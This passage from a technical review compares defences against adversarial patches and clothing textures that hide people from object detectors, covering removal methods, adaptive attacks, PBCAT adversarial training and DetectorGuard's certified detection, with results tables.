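| SAC | segmentation network | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | areas with unusually dense information | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | unusually strong activity inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform about equally well on average, but NutNet's worst result is better than the other two's. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet can also make detection worse, as it did on YOLOv7, where it lowered AP under patch attack from 65.1 to 63.7. Without a blank-patch control, it is unclear how much of the remaining AP loss is due to occlusion.

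A defence can locate a patch accurately and still fail to restore the detection. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks, even though its masks were only average. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the average precision (AP) of the attacked objects. Whether the removed area was filled with black, grey or a reconstructed image made little difference.

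Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to remove. SAC did not improve AP against one kind. Earlier researchers had attributed this difficulty to a lack of fine, high-contrast detail, but Zheng and colleagues found about as much in these patches as in others. They argue that these patches are hard to remove because the defences were trained on different ones. However, natural-looking patches are also weaker attacks. AP stayed above 70 without any defence, so there was less to restore.

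Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the researchers' larger collection of patches raised AP by an average of 15 points, which supports the argument about training data. SAC's AP against the patch by Wu and colleagues rose from 4.2 to 71.3, even though that patch was not in the new training set.

The ranking changed somewhat when Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 m. Several other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

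### When the attacker knows the defence

The table above covers only patches trained without knowledge of the defence. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues used adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN to test ten defences that filter or remove patches, two forms of adversarial training and their own method. The table below gives AP for people when the detector is attacked with the patch by Thys and colleagues or with one of two clothing textures, AdvTexture (a repeating pattern) and AdvCaT (a camouflage design). They rendered the textures on a 3D model of a person.

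| Defence | Clean, Inria | Patch | Clean, 3D model | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the ten filtering and removal defences kept AP above 6 against either texture. SAC had barely weakened in its own adaptive test, but that test placed only one square, at a random position, in each image. A texture covers most of the clothing and has no square outline for SAC to complete. Even if SAC found the whole texture, blacking it out would remove most of the person.

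Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. They repeated the attack from SAC's original paper, and the patches bypassed SAC easily. They could train directly against NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, whose outputs have usable gradients, and they got past LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD held up well, but they had no gradient through its segmentation model and could only make the patch resemble its surroundings. PAD may therefore have held up because the attack was weak.

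Jedi and Zmask have been considered relatively robust because a patch must lose some of its strength to evade them. That may be true of small patches, but the AP of 2.3 under AdvTexture with Jedi as the defence shows that a texture can evade Jedi and still hide the person.

*DisPatch* reports that it survives adaptive attacks too. Its attacker adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_attack + α × (average change in the patch's pixels after regeneration)

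The patch's two training goals, hiding people and changing little when regenerated, conflicted throughout training. As α rose from 0 to 5, the patch changed less when regenerated but hid people less well, and YOLOv3's mAP without the defence rose from 49.8 to 85.7. With the defence, mAP stayed between 90 and 91.

This is a fairly weak adaptive attack. Its main loss still measures how well the patch fools the undefended detector, whereas the objective at the start of this section would measure detection after regeneration. A patch could change a lot during regeneration and still work afterwards. The test also covered only YOLOv3 and two kinds of patch. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the defence independently.

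### Training the detector on patched images

Adversarial training did little for Saha and colleagues on YOLOv2, but PBCAT made it work much better on Faster R-CNN. For each training image, the method does the following:

1. Choose a random position for a square within an object's box, with sides about 28% of the box's diagonal. Each object has a 50% chance of getting one.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the half where pixel changes affect the detector's loss most.
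3. Change those pixels by up to 64 levels out of 255 to raise the loss.
4. Add faint noise of up to 4 levels over the whole image, also chosen to raise the loss.
5. Update the detector's weights to lower the loss.

The patch's position is random because a fixed position would reveal where the object's box should be. One gradient calculation serves both the attack and the weight update, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

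This defence depends on the faint noise. Training on patches alone left AP at 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. Larger training patches were no substitute for the noise. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the patch width cut AP under AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, possibly because such a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

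PBCAT was tested against attacks trained directly on the hardened detector, with full access to its gradients, so its results are better evidence than most. The attacks still reduce AP by about a third from its clean level under both textures. The ablation tests give 63.3 for AdvTexture and the main table gives 60.2, but the difference is too small to affect this conclusion.

The benefit also varies between detectors. Under AdvTexture, AP was 55.1 for FCOS and 16.8 for DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Under AdvCaT, it was 26.0 for FCOS and 56.8 for DN-DETR. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO. They report that the hardened Faster R-CNN detected people wearing printed adversarial clothing in most frames of four videos, but they give no exact rate.

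*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* studied several rounds of attack and defence on YOLOv10. In each round, the researchers trained one or three patches against the latest version of the detector, then retrained the detector with those patches pasted onto a quarter of the people.

Hardening barely affected performance on clean images, where AP stayed at 0.58 or 0.59, and it helped against patches from the first round. But new patches trained on a hardened detector still lowered its AP. Retraining only on the latest three patches made the detector less resistant to older ones. Including all earlier patches solved that problem, but hardening still restored only part of the lost performance.

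PBCAT creates new perturbations throughout training, whereas the YOLOv10 detector was trained on only a few finished patches in each round. This may explain why the YOLOv10 detector's resistance was narrower, though the two studies used different detectors and attacks. The patches used to harden the YOLOv10 detector were also larger than the test patches, at 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's bounding box instead of 50%.

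An attacker with access to a hardened detector may also be able to use it to make better patches for other detectors. Patches from the second round lowered the average AP of 21 ordinary YOLO detectors more than those from the first. Later rounds tended to produce even stronger patches, though not steadily, when the hardening included all earlier patches. When it included only the latest ones, the patches' effect on ordinary detectors weakened after the second round.

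### DetectorGuard and certified detection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it, however the attacker designs the pattern. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, gave the first such proof for hiding attacks on object detectors. Their system leaves the ordinary detector unchanged and runs a second network beside it:

1. The ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, produces its boxes.
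2. The second network turns a 416 by 416 image into a grid of 48 by 48 positions. Each position depends on only 33 by 33 pixels and gives a score for every class. The system raises negative scores to zero.
3. A window of 8 by 8 positions slides over the grid. The system adds up the evidence in each window and adds the result to every position inside it.
4. It ignores class labels and marks each position whose highest object score exceeds a threshold.
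5. If one of the ordinary detector's boxes contains any marked positions, the system erases all the marks inside that box.
6. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, it outputs the ordinary detector's boxes.

Saha and colleagues found that a small receptive field protects a detector but makes it much less accurate. DetectorGuard limits this loss of accuracy by using a second network, with a small receptive field, only to check YOLOv4's output. If the second network misses an object that YOLOv4 finds, the system keeps YOLOv4's box.

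The proof relies on how little of the grid a patch can reach. A patch 32 pixels wide affects at most

(32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8

positions in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. Because scores can't go below zero, the worst an attacker can do is erase all the evidence at those positions. For each possible patch position, Xiang and Mittal set the affected scores to zero and check whether a dense cluster still remains on the object. If it does for every position, and the system finds the object in the clean image, they certify the object.

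If an object is certified, the system will either raise an alarm or output a box that covers at least part of the object, whatever pattern is in a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels at any of the positions checked. The box can be too small or have the wrong label. In a crowd, it could be a neighbour's box that happens to cover the hidden person.

The table gives the results with YOLOv4. The last three columns show the share of all objects that Xiang and Mittal could certify, depending on where the patch may be. They set YOLOv4's confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of objects in clean images (60% for COCO).

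| Dataset | AP without and with the defence | False alarms | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 92.9, 92.4 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 73.6, 73.4 | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1, 92.4 | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The guarantee therefore covers few objects, especially when the patch is on the object, as with a shirt or a sticker. The detector may still find an uncertified object during a real attack, since certification assumes the worst possible patch pattern and position. Certification requires the object's true bounding box, so an operator watching live video can't tell which objects the guarantee covers.

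The figures are low partly because about 45% of the objects in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch. But shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels on Pascal VOC raised the share of objects certified against a patch placed on them by only 2.8 percentage points, so patch size is not the only limit. The second network often misses objects even without an attack, and Xiang and Mittal expect better networks to raise the figures. Lowering the second network's threshold would certify more objects but cause more false alarms.

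The permitted patch is also small compared with those in printed tests. If a person 1.7 m tall holds a 40 cm patch, the patch reaches the certified width of 32 pixels when the person is 136 pixels tall, and exceeds it if the person moves closer to the camera. Adding a second patch also weakens the guarantee. In a test on only 50 images, allowing two patches of 32 by 32 pixels cut the share certified with patches on the object from 8.7% to 3.1%.

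The false-alarm rates are per image, so at 30 frames per second, a rate of 1.7% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Combining evidence across frames, as the memory in some production cars does, might remove brief false alarms, but Xiang and Mittal leave video to future work. The second network adds little delay if it runs on its own graphics card, but roughly doubles the processing time if it shares one with the detector.

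Zheng and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and a later certified defence, ObjectSeeker, with the removal methods on a T-SEA patch. YOLOv3's AP was 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. This comparison favours removal, because restoring boxes raises AP, while DetectorGuard responds to an attack with an alarm. NutNet is the better choice against a patch made without knowledge of the defence, but its score does not guarantee protection against other patches.
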